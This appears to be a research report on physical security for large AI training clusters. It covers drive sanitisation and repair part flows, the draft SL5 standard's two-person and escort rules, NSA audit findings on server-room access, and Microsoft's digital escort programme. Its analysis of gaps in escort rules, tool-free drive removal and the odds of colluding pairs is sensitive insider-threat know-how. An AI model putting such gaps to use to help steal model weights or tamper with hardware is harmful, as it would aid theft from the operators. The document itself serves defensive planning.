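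Sanitising means making the data impractical to recover. A guide from Truyo on US defence contractor requirements describes overwriting the data, purging it with stronger methods such as secure erasure, and physically destroying the media. Overwriting works only if the drive still accepts commands, and a failed drive may not. An operator that encrypted the drive from the start can instead destroy the encryption key, which makes the data unreadable even if the drive has failed.

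That protection depends on staff keeping encryption on. In Nvidia's procedure for replacing a drive, the administrator disables encryption before rebuilding the array and can turn it back on afterwards. An administrator who forgot to turn it back on would leave new data unencrypted, and staff might not notice until another drive failed. NIST's rules already require operators to check after maintenance that any affected security controls still work.

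Returning failed drives looks impractical at SL5. RAND would limit the data leaving a completely isolated network to 50 gigabytes a month by all routes, except for weights inside specially protected hardware. It would also require removals of information to be rare and each to be approved by several people. One 3.84-terabyte drive could hold as much data as the limit allows in 77 months. An erased drive would not count toward the limit in principle, but the operator may be unable to prove that a failed drive is empty.

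Customers can sometimes pay to keep failed drives. Nvidia's *M.2 Boot Drive Assembly Replacement*, which covers a different server, says that customers with a media retention policy may be able to keep failed drives and destroy them. An operator with strict security needs should arrange this for every type of drive in the cluster. Destroying a whole compute tray would cost far more than destroying a drive, because GPUs make up most of the tray's value.

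### The flow of parts at 100 repairs a day

At 100 hands-on repairs a day, the example corresponds to a cluster of about 500,000 GPUs under the middle estimate, or about 200,000 under the high estimate. The mix of repairs below is a placeholder because the public records do not show how many NVL72 repairs are of each type. It includes 20 cases in which reseating a tray fixes the fault, so no part has to enter or leave. Transceiver repairs would be additional.

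| Repair | Number a day | Parts in | Parts out | Healthy GPUs offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tray swap | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Switch tray swap | 5 | 5 | 5 | 360 |
| Cache drive swap | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| Power part swap | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Compute tray reseat | 20 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** | **80** | **630** |

If the site sent every failed part out, 160 parts would therefore cross its boundary each day. The 50 new compute trays would bring in 200 GPUs to attest and at least 300 other devices with firmware or software. At Lenovo's limit of four trays per pallet, the compute trays alone would need 13 pallets in each direction.

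Tools could easily outnumber the parts. If a technician brought the six hose kits, torque screwdriver and bit for each of the 55 tray swaps and then took them away, the site would have to check:

55 × 8 × 2 = 880 tool movements a day

Keeping a set of tools inside would reduce this to almost zero. Banning the outside technician's laptop would eliminate fewer movements but probably reduce risk more.

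Technicians would also remove drives from failed trays, and these drives can stay inside the building. With five drives per tray, the 50 failed compute trays would yield 250 drives. If technicians moved the working drives into the replacement trays, the site would need to destroy only the 15 failed cache drives. If it destroyed every drive removed from a tray, the total would be 265 a day.

The cost depends on prices that change quickly and on the terms of each warranty. With placeholder values of $1,000 for a drive and $150,000 for a compute tray without its drives, replacing destroyed parts would cost:

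| Policy | Calculation | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy failed drives only | 15 × $1,000 × 365 | $5.5 million |
| Destroy all removed drives | 265 × $1,000 × 365 | $97 million |
| Destroy all failed compute trays, not counting drives | 50 × $150,000 × 365 | $2.7 billion |

The last policy would destroy about 15% of the compute trays in a 500,000-GPU campus each year, including many GPUs that still worked. Destroying failed drives and returning trays without storage is much cheaper, if the operator can erase the remaining flash memory. If it cannot, the operator could ask the manufacturer to repair trays inside the secure site, which would keep the working GPUs in use and require destroying only small components.

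The healthy GPUs that go offline are a minor loss by comparison. If each repair kept them out of service for two days, about 1,260 would be idle at any time, or 0.25% of a 500,000-GPU campus. Switch-tray repairs account for more than half of that total, though they make up only 5% of repairs. The operator could therefore save more computing time by scheduling switch-tray repairs well than by rushing compute-tray repairs.

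## Two-person and escort rules in the draft SL5 standard

Checks on parts and tools achieve little if the person carrying them can work unobserved. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (version 0.1, March 2026) has a two-sentence rule on who may enter the most protected areas of an AI data centre and who must watch them. The same tray swap could require one person at the rack or three, depending on who does the work and how the operator interprets the rule.

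### Who wrote the draft, and for what threat

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft after nine months of workshops and research at the SL5 Task Force. About 100 people took part in the technical work, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. The draft's acknowledgements include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, but state that being thanked does not imply agreeing with everything in the document. They therefore show that the companies contributed, but not that they would accept the burden of the entry rule.

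The draft SL5 standard is meant to protect against a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research. The draft covers sabotage as well as theft, so a technician who damages a server is part of the threat even if they steal nothing.

A copy of the standard dated 4 June 2026, posted outside the task force's official website, is still numbered version 0.1. Thiergart and colleagues count 43 controls in it, in the same ten groups as in March. The most important change for technicians is the new wording of the vetting rule.

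### The wording of the entry rule

The draft builds on NIST's general catalogue of security controls. One control, PE-2(3), restricts who may enter a facility without an escort. NIST lets the organisation choose the qualification, which could be a security clearance, a formal authorisation, or a need for access to all the information in the system.

Thiergart and colleagues chose a clearance of their own design, SenL-5, the highest of five private vetting levels. Their version has three requirements:

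- Only SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone unescorted.
- Two authorised people must be present at all times.
- Everyone else, including SenL-4 holders and vendors, needs continuous escort by a SenL-5 holder, with all activities logged.

SenL-5 is an odd requirement for repair work because the draft describes it as the level for custodians of the weights, the few people trusted with the model itself. A technician who replaces power supplies does not need that trust but must hold SenL-5 to work without an escort.

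Clearing technicians to SenL-5 could weaken another safeguard, the draft's rule that two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must approve sensitive operations on the weights. If an operator cleared 100 technicians, it would have 100 more people at the level required of that custodian. The operator can avoid this by granting entry to the hall and authority over the weights as separate permissions, which the draft allows but does not spell out.

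### Whether training servers are in a Red Zone

Training servers for the most sensitive models clearly fall under the entry rule. Systems that need direct access to the weights, including training systems, must run in Weight Enclaves. These enclaves are part of the isolated SL5 Network, whose hardware must all be in Red Zones. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, in the June copy, keeps this arrangement.

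The rule also covers racks outside the enclaves. AI-run research experiments take place elsewhere on the SL5 Network, so the servers that run them are also in Red Zones. Switches and storage are too, because any system with network access to protected information must be in a Red Zone. Even if a rack holds no weights, an operator can exempt it from the entry rule only by cutting every network path between it and the protected systems.

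It is less clear when a model becomes sensitive enough for the rule to apply. The draft protects "covered models", which are models that pass capability thresholds the company sets. A model has few capabilities at the start of training and might not pass any threshold for weeks. A cautious operator would still apply the rule from the first day of training, because it could not easily re-inspect thousands of servers that technicians had already opened unsupervised.

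SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* also lists as unresolved whether a Weight Enclave should be physically separate at the level of the rack, the room or the building. If each rack were its own enclave, a technician could stand in the hall without entering an enclave, and a locked rack door could enforce a stricter rule than the hall door. If the enclave were a building, everyone inside the building would already be in the enclave.

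Opening a rack also removes a layer of shielding. Racks that process covered models need enclosures that weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. When a technician opens an NVL72 rack to replace one compute tray, the other 17 could still be running, with only the shielding around the Red Zone in place. The draft sets no rule on whether the operator must first move work off those trays.

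### Two people in the hall or at each rack

"Present at all times" could mean either that two authorised people must be somewhere in the Red Zone or that they must be together wherever anyone is working.

Whether the rule applies to the whole hall or to each rack makes a large difference in a big hall. Meta's Llama 3 cluster had about 1,500 racks in one building. Two technicians at opposite ends of such a building would satisfy a hall-wide rule, though neither could see what the other was doing. In a busy hall, a hall-wide rule would also require almost no extra staff, because two cleared people would usually be there anyway. Ten cleared technicians could carry out ten repairs at once, whereas a rule applied at each rack would require 20 people for the same repairs.

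The Secure Controls Framework's *Dual Authorization for Physical Access* is an example of a rule that applies only at the door. Two authorised people with separate cards, keys or PINs must open a highly sensitive area together, but the rule does not require them to stay together afterwards. The draft's own door requirement is weaker because it does not ensure that a second authorised person enters. Every Red Zone entrance must have a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, with sensors to stop one person following another in without authorisation. If a mantrap admits people one at a time, the first person into an empty hall is briefly alone.

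RAND's benchmark for SL5 is closer to a two-person rule for each rack, because nobody may "interact with the system alone" and the others present must be trusted, authorised staff. NIST's definition of two-person control leads to the same result, because it requires each person to be able to detect a wrong procedure, which nobody can do from 100 metres away.

Only the rack version addresses the main risk, because a technician can remove an NVL72 cache drive without tools and a colleague elsewhere in the hall would not notice. Cameras aimed at each rack might reasonably replace the second person on minor jobs, but the draft does not include that option.

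"At all times" probably means that two people must be present whenever anyone is. Read literally, it would also require two people in a hall where no work is going on. But the draft requires motion detectors inside Red Zones, which would be of little use in a space that always had people in it. It also adopts government alarm rules that set a response time of five minutes where sensitive material is in the open and 15 minutes where it is locked in approved containers while the room is empty.

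### Two people or three for a vendor repair

A vendor's engineer does not count towards the two authorised people, so if the two-person rule applies at the rack, three people must be there while the engineer works. If the rule applies to the whole hall, one escort at the rack is enough, as long as another SenL-5 holder is in the hall.

| Who does the repair | People at the rack, hall rule | People at the rack, rack rule |
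|---|---|---|
| One SenL-5 technician | 1 | 2 |
| One SenL-4 technician | 2 | 3 |
| One vendor engineer | 2 | 3 |
| Two vendor engineers sharing an escort | 3 | 4 |

The draft makes no exception to two-person integrity for escorted visits. An operator could still argue that such visits are an exception, and that two people, the escort and the vendor, are enough even under the rack rule. But a lone escort would then have more freedom than a lone SenL-5 technician, and a dishonest one could tamper with a server in front of a vendor who had never seen the site before.

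Nuclear security rules separate the roles of escort and second person. In an old guide for nuclear sites, the US nuclear regulator (NRC) notes that an escort does not need the technical knowledge that the "two man concept" requires. An escort keeps a visitor from wandering, while the second person in a two-person team has to understand the work. One SenL-5 technician could do both jobs but would still be only one authorised person.

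The draft also sets no limit on how many visitors one escort may watch. One escort can realistically watch two engineers continuously if they are working on the same tray, but not four engineers at four racks, even in the same aisle. An escort who is helping to steer a lift or hold a cable is not watching the visitors, so jobs that need extra help may need an extra person. A workable site rule would be one escort per open rack, with no hands-on work for the escort.

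The draft also leaves some details of logging open. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, describes recording escorted people's access to sensitive areas as standard practice. The draft requires a log of *activities*, which is more than names and times. For a repair, the log should at least identify the tray, the parts that went in and out, and the people who watched. The draft does not specify who writes the log. If the escort does, a dishonest escort controls the only account of the visit, so a camera recording or the server's own record of removed parts would be a useful check.

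Where the draft sets no value, the operator chooses one, and the operator's own security chief or site security manager certifies that the facility complies. The company that pays for the second and third person can therefore decide they are unnecessary and approve its own decision. Thiergart and colleagues list this kind of self-certification among their open questions.

### Missing maintenance rules

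The draft includes none of the maintenance (MA) controls in NIST's catalogue, and neither does the June copy. The omission is partly deliberate, because version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete standard on Impact Level 6, a US defence department baseline for cloud systems, which incorporates other government frameworks. Rules for maintenance staff could come from that baseline.

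The task force's separate vetting framework might also help. According to the draft, the framework contains definitions of the levels, vetting procedures, decision criteria and "operational safeguards". Maintenance is not on that list, although the safeguards could include some rules for it.

NIST's control MA-5, reproduced in FedRAMP's *Maintenance Personnel*, would settle several questions. It requires the operator to keep a list of authorised maintenance staff or companies and to check that anyone working without an escort has the required access rights. An enhancement, MA-5(1), requires people who lack clearances or are not US citizens to be escorted by staff who are fully cleared, authorised and technically qualified.

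The draft requires only that escorts hold the clearance. Under PE-2(3), a SenL-5 researcher could escort a vendor's engineer without knowing what a normal tray swap looks like. Adding MA-5(1) would exclude that researcher and limit escorts to people with both the clearance and hardware training. In practice, most of them would be the operator's own technicians, and escorting would take time away from repairs.

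MA-5(1) also requires staff to clear a system's memory and disconnect its storage before an uncleared person starts work, which is hard to do in a dense rack. If "the system" means one compute tray, the rule affects four GPUs. If it means the rack, staff would have to stop all 72, and if it means the cluster, no vendor could work during a training run. A large operator would probably often rely on the alternative controls that NIST allows.

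### RAND's stricter rule for outsiders

Unlike the draft, RAND's 2024 benchmarks bar third parties from ever accessing the weights or the "protected setup" (the isolated equipment that stores them) at SL4 and above. RAND says this setup can be a single device or a whole data centre. If it is a whole data centre, a vendor's engineer cannot enter, even with an escort.

| | NIST MA-5(1) | RAND SL4 and SL5 | Draft SL5 standard |
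|---|---|---|---|
| Outside vendor at the rack | Yes, with an escort | No | Yes, with an escort |
| Escort's qualifications | Cleared, authorised and technically qualified | No vendor escorts | SenL-5 |
| Authorised person working alone | Allowed | Banned at SL5 | Banned |
| Record of visits | Not specified | Paper and digital log of every entry | Log of all activities |

RAND's entry rule is also stricter for employees. At SL4, guards and digital systems must prevent any individual or pair from reaching the protected setup without further approval. Two conspiring technicians would still need a third person to let them in. SL5 adds multiple armed guards at all times. RAND intends these benchmarks for calibration, not as a formal standard, so an operator could follow the draft without meeting them.

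To satisfy both, an operator would have to train its own staff to do every repair inside the protected area, or move failed equipment out before a vendor touched it. Either option is harder for NVL72 racks, where customers have to contact Nvidia for most part replacements.

RAND also expects operators to put security ahead of availability at SL5, even during an outage. If the second authorised person is ill, for example, a broken server has to wait for repair. Spare servers make this rule much easier to follow.

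### Whether RAND's access caps can include technicians

RAND's SL3 benchmark, which also applies at SL4 and SL5, limits how many people may have each kind of access to the weights. At most 100 people may run their own code under strict output limits, 50 may have direct access on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies.

The limit of 50 would be very tight if it included technicians. At 100,000 GPUs, the middle estimates are 24 visits a day for servers and 15 for network links. Suppose each visit takes two people one hour, and each employee works about 35 hours a week, or five a day averaged over the week:

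39 visits × 2 people × 1 hour ÷ 5 hours = 16 people

With two-hour visits, repairs would need 31 people. RAND's suggested weekly inspections would add 198 racks a day. If a pair of inspectors spent 15 minutes on each rack, which is a placeholder figure, inspections would need another 20 people. Repairs and inspections together would then need 36 to 51 people. With only 50 places available, that would leave few or none for the researchers who need access for their work. These figures assume that staff are never idle between jobs, so real teams would be larger. Short visits, such as those to reseat a transceiver, would reduce the numbers somewhat.

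RAND probably did not mean the caps to include technicians. The caps apply to permitted interfaces, the approved ways for engineers to use the weights through software, and a technician needs no account on the machine. But someone with an open server and the right equipment may be able to reach data that the software protects. The caps limit the number of people an adversary could recruit, and an uncapped list of technicians weakens that protection.

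A separate limit on physical access would be more realistic. The operator could assign technicians to particular halls so that no technician could reach every rack, and keep them away from the storage that holds complete checkpoints. Neither RAND nor the draft sets such a limit.

### Vetting and its limits

A candidate for any SenL level fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's security clearance form. The company checks it against sources that a private employer can lawfully use. For SenL-4 and SenL-5, investigators also interview the candidate and referees. SenL-3 holders must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, SenL-4 adds notice of travel, and SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after the person leaves the company. Monitoring becomes more intensive at each level.

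Under the draft, the company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. RAND recommends screening anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems every six months, which would probably include technicians. For 100 technicians, the 13-month schedule requires about 92 screenings a year, compared with 200 under RAND's. Continuous monitoring may catch some problems sooner than either schedule.

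Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and doubt that it is enough for the threat they describe. RAND's estimates support that doubt. RAND estimates that bribing staff, extorting them and placing a candidate in a job each have an over 80% chance of success in the most capable states' top-priority operations. These estimates are for an arbitrary target, so strong vetting should lower the chances, but nobody knows by how much.

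The June copy offers two routes in response. According to the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a formal partnership with the government would give the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. Under this partnership, official reinvestigation rules would replace the 13-month schedule. Companies could instead use the SenL levels without government participation, though information from the government would help greatly.

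The new wording also does not match the architecture page. It requires vetting for unescorted access to *Weight Enclaves*, while the architecture page still requires SenL-5 for unescorted access to the larger *Red Zones*. This leaves unclear what vetting a technician would need for research servers outside the enclaves. The architecture page also does not specify whether a government clearance could replace SenL-5 for unescorted access, although that is presumably the intention.

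Two-person integrity is meant to compensate for weak vetting, because an adversary has to recruit two people instead of one. How well it works depends on how the operator forms the pairs. Suppose an adversary has recruited two of 100 cleared technicians. There are 4,950 possible pairs, so if the operator picked a random pair for each of 39 daily visits, the two would work together about once every

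4,950 ÷ 39 = 127 days

If the operator instead drew new pairs each month, two conspirators would have a 1 in 99 chance of being paired each month. This would happen about once every eight years on average, but they would then have a whole month together. NIST suggests rotating two-person duties to reduce collusion, but very frequent rotation gives existing conspirators more chances to be paired. In either case, staff should not be able to choose their partners or swap shifts freely.

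### The case for starting early, and the objections

Thiergart and colleagues accept that some of their requirements depart significantly from current practice. They argue that companies can meet these requirements by 2028 or 2029 if they begin now, because buildings, chips and vetting programmes take years to prepare. The aim, according to *About* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is for a company to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The company therefore needs a pool of vetted repair technicians before it decides, because it could not safely recruit, screen and train them all in six months. The draft leaves the conditions for provisional access during vetting to the separate framework.

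In *Security*, a talk given before the draft, Thiergart (2025) argued that US government clearances are too slow for the AI industry, that many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and that strict limits on sharing information would reduce productivity too much. These objections apply mainly to researchers. Technicians already work on site and can do their jobs without knowing how a model was trained, so dividing up their access should reduce productivity less. Slow vetting is a greater problem for technicians, though, because each vacancy could leave a shift without a second authorised person.

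There is little published criticism of the entry rule itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis published the month before the draft, found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. It recommended adapting NIST's catalogue, as the task force did. It also warned that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain an incident. A site manager with an idle rack and only one cleared technician on shift would face the same pressure.

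Official guidance does not yet fill the gap. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from July, covers the computing environment but leaves buildings, supply chains and personnel to a later initiative.

Thiergart and colleagues say privacy laws, particularly in California and Illinois, may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff. They have not settled how to screen people from outside the US to an equivalent standard. An operator could choose a site in a state with fewer restrictions on monitoring, but would still have to recruit enough people there who could pass the vetting.

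The MATS recruitment page *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* describes plans to build a mock SL5 data centre with leading AI companies and test its physical security. Tests there could show how long an escorted tray swap takes and how often a repair has to wait for a second person. A small prototype would reveal much less about whether an operator can keep enough cleared people on every shift for years.

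## Two-person rules and escorts in practice at the NSA and Microsoft

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Microsoft have both tried rules like those in the draft SL5 standard. The NSA announced a two-person rule for its server rooms in 2013, and its inspectors were still finding faults with it in 2021. Microsoft's escorts supervised work on US defence cloud systems but often lacked the skill to judge it.

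### The NSA's two-person rule

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the agency's systems. After the first disclosures in June 2013, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, promised a "two-man rule" for its 1,000 system administrators. Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) reported that the rule would require a second check on each attempt to access sensitive information.

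A month later, Alexander extended the idea to physical access. According to CBS News' *Officials say new anti-leak measures set at NSA*, he said that server rooms holding such data were now locked and that only a two-person team could enter. He also said that the NSA had some 15,000 sites to fix, some with only one system administrator. Those sites would need a second person to follow the rule. A large AI campus would rarely be that short-staffed during the day, but it could be on a night shift.

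The server-room rule became one of 40 measures in a programme called Secure the Net. The NSA set a deadline of June 2015, and that month it told Congress that it had completed 34 of the measures.

### Unlocked racks in the 2016 audit

Congress then asked for an independent check, and the Department of Defense Inspector General wrote *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The report was secret until June 2017, when the government released a redacted version in response to a freedom of information request (Government Executive, 2017).

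The auditors chose seven measures they considered especially important for security. They visited NSA headquarters, NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University where the NSA was a tenant. To check the server-room rule, they read procedures and logs, interviewed data-centre managers and tried to get into server racks.

| Measure | Auditors' rating |
|---|---|
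| Create tiers of administrator access | Effective |
| Count the system administrators | Effective |
| Require two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial |
| Require two-stage login for administrators | Partial |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | Not effective |

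Auditors from the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the four NSA sites followed consistent procedures for authorising people to enter the rooms, but that controls inside were weaker. They found racks and sensitive equipment unlocked at three of the sites, all except headquarters. The NSA had no guidance on managing rack keys, and there was too little oversight of people and equipment inside the rooms. The auditors did not pick the sites at random, so the three-in-four figure is not an estimate for the whole agency. Redactions remove most of the detail about how the two-person rule worked, including how often anyone was alone.

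If the SL5 entry rule applies to the hall as a whole, rack locks would be the main barrier to someone working alone, but only if the operator controlled the keys. At 72 GPUs per rack, 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,400 racks, too many to manage with metal keys kept in a cabinet. An electronic lock that opens only for an active repair ticket, and only after two people present their badges, would enforce the rule at the rack and record who was there.

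The audit also shows that an organisation can report a measure as complete without achieving its purpose. Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access, which gives more control over its systems than ordinary users have. It made some of them reapply and reported a reduction, although it could not document the original number. The total then rose steadily. The NSA made the same mistake with staff who were allowed to move data on removable media. The list of these staff had become corrupted, so officials compared new applications with an unsupported estimate and declared success in March 2014. The number of approved staff grew over the next 12 months. An AI company that wants to limit access to its racks therefore needs an accurate list of technicians before it sets a target.

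The NSA agreed with all the recommendations but called its progress "a good news story", given the size of its network and the need to keep operating. It said that no single measure could eliminate the threat from insiders, and that the urgency after the leak had forced it to act before it could plan. The Inspector General accepted that the situation was urgent but still thought the agency should have had a strategy with a way to measure progress.

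### Later inspections

In July 2019, Defense One (2019) reported that the NSA's inspector general had again found data centres and equipment rooms without proper two-person access controls. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) lists the same finding among its significant outstanding recommendations, eight years after Alexander's announcement. The wording barely changed, so the later report may reflect old recommendations that were still open rather than new failures. Neither account gives the number of sites affected.

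Two other findings from 2021 are relevant to repair work. The NSA had too few people to consistently carry out two-person checks on the rules that direct its surveillance. Those checks were office work, but a staff shortage would undermine a two-person rule in a server hall in the same way. The agency's security branch also could not account for 46% of its forms for items confiscated from visitors and staff, because paper copies passed through several offices. A paper log of tools and parts at a busy data centre could fail for the same reason.

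Other defence sites have had even more basic lapses. Auditors of facilities holding US missile-defence information found some server rooms without locks and others where keys were kept in unlocked filing cabinets (Euronews, 2018). One data-centre manager did not know that staff were supposed to secure racks and keys.

Given this record, the SL5 Task Force's goal of activating SL5 within six months looks ambitious. An AI company has far fewer sites than the NSA and can build the controls into new halls, but it has much more repair work per hall. It would therefore need to practise the two-person rule on ordinary repairs well before activation.

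### Microsoft's digital escorts

At Microsoft, the escorts who supervised engineers did not have enough expertise. In July 2025, the US news organisation ProPublica reported that engineers in China had helped the company maintain Defense Department cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, including material that directly supported military operations.

The Defense Department required people handling this data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft relied on a global workforce, so it hired US citizens with security clearances, known as digital escorts, to stand between the foreign engineers and the systems. A typical job went as follows:

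1. An engineer in China filed an online ticket to take on a repair or update.
2. An escort in the United States accepted the ticket and met the engineer in a video call.
3. The engineer briefly described the job and sent the commands.
4. The escort copied the commands into the government system.

All of this work was remote. The foreign engineers had no direct control of the system, but the escorts often could not tell whether the commands were safe. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said that an escort would not know if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. He thought that the escort provided "a recording and a witness" and could stop a suspicious session, and that an engineer could disrupt only a limited number of systems.

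Hiring helps explain the skills gap. One contractor, Insight Global, advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a clearance, and technical skills were only preferred. A current escort told ProPublica that training could not cover the range of work, and that they had raised this with Microsoft for several years. An earlier project manager had also doubted that such low pay would attract suitable people.

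Cost also shaped the original design. Defense officials had suggested that Microsoft hire US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with the government for Microsoft, said this would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive. An AI company would face similar pressure to hire the cheapest escort who formally qualifies. The SL5 entry rule would allow this because it requires a clearance but no knowledge of hardware.

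Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that escorts received training in protecting data and preventing harm. It also cited safeguards including automated code reviews and an internal approval process called Lockbox. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort model, said that audit logs and other controls left minimal risk. Insight Global said it assessed its candidates' technical ability.

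These safeguards could catch things that an escort missed. The escort who spoke to ProPublica expected that someone would detect a malicious update, but did not know whether they would do so before it caused damage. ProPublica did not identify an attack by an escorted engineer. Its interviews show that the escorts were poorly placed to detect one, but not how often the whole system would have failed.

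### A security plan that left out the important details

Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement and that the government had approved it. ProPublica later obtained the company's 125-page security plan from February 2025. The plan stated that a screened operator would escort anyone without screening. It did not mention that the unscreened workers included foreigners abroad, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company.

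Microsoft paid an outside assessor, Kratos, to check its compliance each year. A former Microsoft employee said the company was paying for the outcome it wanted, which Kratos strongly denied. Microsoft had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials.

A data centre's security plan could describe vendor visits as "escorted" just as vaguely. To judge the escort rule, an assessor would need to know who employs the escorts, what training they have and how many people each one watches. The assessor would learn more from watching several real repairs than from reading the written procedure. These checks matter particularly under the draft SL5 standard, which allows self-certification.

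### New rules for escorts

In July 2025, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern, an investigation into the engineers' work and an outside audit of the escort programme, ProPublica reported. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked in December how the investigation and audit were progressing.

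New rules followed in September. According to ProPublica, they require three changes:

- Only personnel from "non-adversarial countries" may work on the department's cloud systems.
- Escorts must be technically qualified in the system or technology to which they are providing access.
- Logs must identify the escort and the person escorted, with their country of origin, and record the commands and changes to settings.

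The second requirement brings remote escorts closer to NIST's older guidance for on-site maintenance staff, which already called for technically qualified escorts. The rules keep escorting and still allow engineers from other foreign countries.

In December 2025, Congress wrote the nationality restriction into law. ProPublica describes it as a ban on direct or indirect access by individuals from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, while GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes it as a ban on citizens of foreign countries of concern. The difference between location and citizenship matters more for hardware repairs than for remote support. A technician has to be in Virginia to open a rack there, so a rule based only on location would exclude no one from that work.

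### Applying the lessons to a rack

Microsoft's digital escorts entered every command themselves and could refuse one before it ran. A physical escort has less control, because the vendor's engineer handles the equipment at the rack and the escort can only watch and intervene.

| | Digital escort | Escort at a rack |
|---|---|---|
| Who performs the action | Escort | Technician |
| Main record | Text of every command | Video, part numbers and firmware measurements |
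| Easier to notice | A request to open customer data | A drive removed or a device added |
| Harder to notice | Harmful code in a routine script | An altered part that looks normal |
| Likely reach of one action | Potentially many servers | Usually one tray or rack |

An untrained escort in a data centre could still notice a technician putting a drive in a pocket or walking to the wrong rack. But the escort would probably not know whether the technician should open a particular cover, or whether a small circuit board belongs in the tray. The technician could also block the escort's view by leaning into the rack.

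Teaching escorts to judge hardware repairs should be easier than teaching them to judge cloud software. Lenovo lists only 15 replaceable parts for its GB300 rack, and most have a fixed procedure. An escort could learn those procedures and follow a checklist with photographs of each part. For unusual faults, the escort would still have to be an experienced technician, because the person making the repair may have a good reason to depart from the checklist.

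Better records can also reduce the dependence on one escort's judgment. If the log of each repair included video of the work and firmware measurements from before and after it, another technician could review a sample of the repairs. This would be less effective than reviewing logged commands, because a camera may miss part of the repair and firmware measurements do not detect every physical change.

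### Contractors in commercial data centres

Some operators split ordinary repairs between their own staff and the supplier's technicians, as IBM did. Data centres also use short-term contractors, who may work for a staffing company or the building's owner rather than the company whose model is on the servers.

Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, argue that this creates an easy route for espionage. They focus on colocation, in which several companies rent racks in the same building. Local contractors on short assignments often do routine maintenance there, and servers move in and out constantly. A technician with regular access could plant surveillance equipment or replace a component with an altered one. Shah and Feldman consider the risk greatest overseas, where US regulators have little authority.

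Their argument applies only partly to the largest training clusters. By their figures, colocation makes up more than 90% of public data centres but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. A company with a building to itself, as Meta had for Llama 3, has no competitor's racks a few inches away, but it still needs technicians and replacement parts, so it still faces the risk of an altered component.

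The evidence on contractors also shows only that they have the opportunity to tamper. Shah and Feldman don't describe a case of a maintenance contractor tampering with an AI server. Their main example is a Chinese-owned facility near a US missile base, which officials shut down in 2024 because of fears about the owner. The lack of a public case is weak reassurance, though, because an implant could go unnoticed and a company that found one might not announce it.

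Short assignments have mixed effects on the risk. A contractor who stays for two weeks has less time than a permanent technician to learn which racks matter and plan an attack, but their employer also has less time to notice suspicious behaviour and a shorter record to check. An intelligence service may also find it easier to place someone through a staffing company than to get them a permanent job.

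Shah and Feldman mention that commercial sites have keycard doors, cameras and access logs, although they believe a technician could easily bypass them. These measures still make an attack riskier and help investigators narrow the list of suspects. They work better when they cover each rack, because if ten people are in a hall, the door log can't show which of them opened a particular server.

Background checks may also miss technicians who only handle equipment. Microsoft told Fox News that all personnel and contractors with privileged access must pass federally approved checks, but "privileged access" usually refers to control over software. An AI company should therefore vet people who can touch the equipment as well as those who can log in.

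Shah and Feldman recommend government standards for entry, staff screening and hardware checks at sites with sensitive AI projects. The United States has made little progress towards such standards. A January 2025 rule would have controlled where companies could store model weights and how data centres protected them, but it has in effect been abandoned. For now, the strictness of these controls depends largely on the operator and its contracts.

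### Attention and collusion over thousands of visits

Neither the NSA audit nor ProPublica's investigation of Microsoft measured how often a watcher detects wrongdoing. The auditors tested racks and procedures, and ProPublica relied on documents and interviews. Placeholder values can illustrate the effects of fatigue and collusion, but an operator would have to measure its own values.

If one person in a two-person repair is the attacker, only one honest observer remains. If that observer notices tampering half the time, half of all attempts succeed. A vendor visit with two authorised staff has two observers. If each independently notices half of all attempts, at least one of them notices 75% (1 − 0.5²). That figure falls towards 50% if one of them watches less closely because they assume the other is paying attention.

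Observers find it harder to stay attentive when the work is repetitive. The middle estimate for 100,000 GPUs is 39 rack visits a day, or about 14,200 a year, and almost none will be malicious. If observers wrongly raise a concern on 1% of visits, they will cause about 142 false alarms a year. If one visit a year is malicious and observers catch half of such visits, there will be about 285 false alarms for every real detection. Staff could easily start treating alarms as a nuisance.

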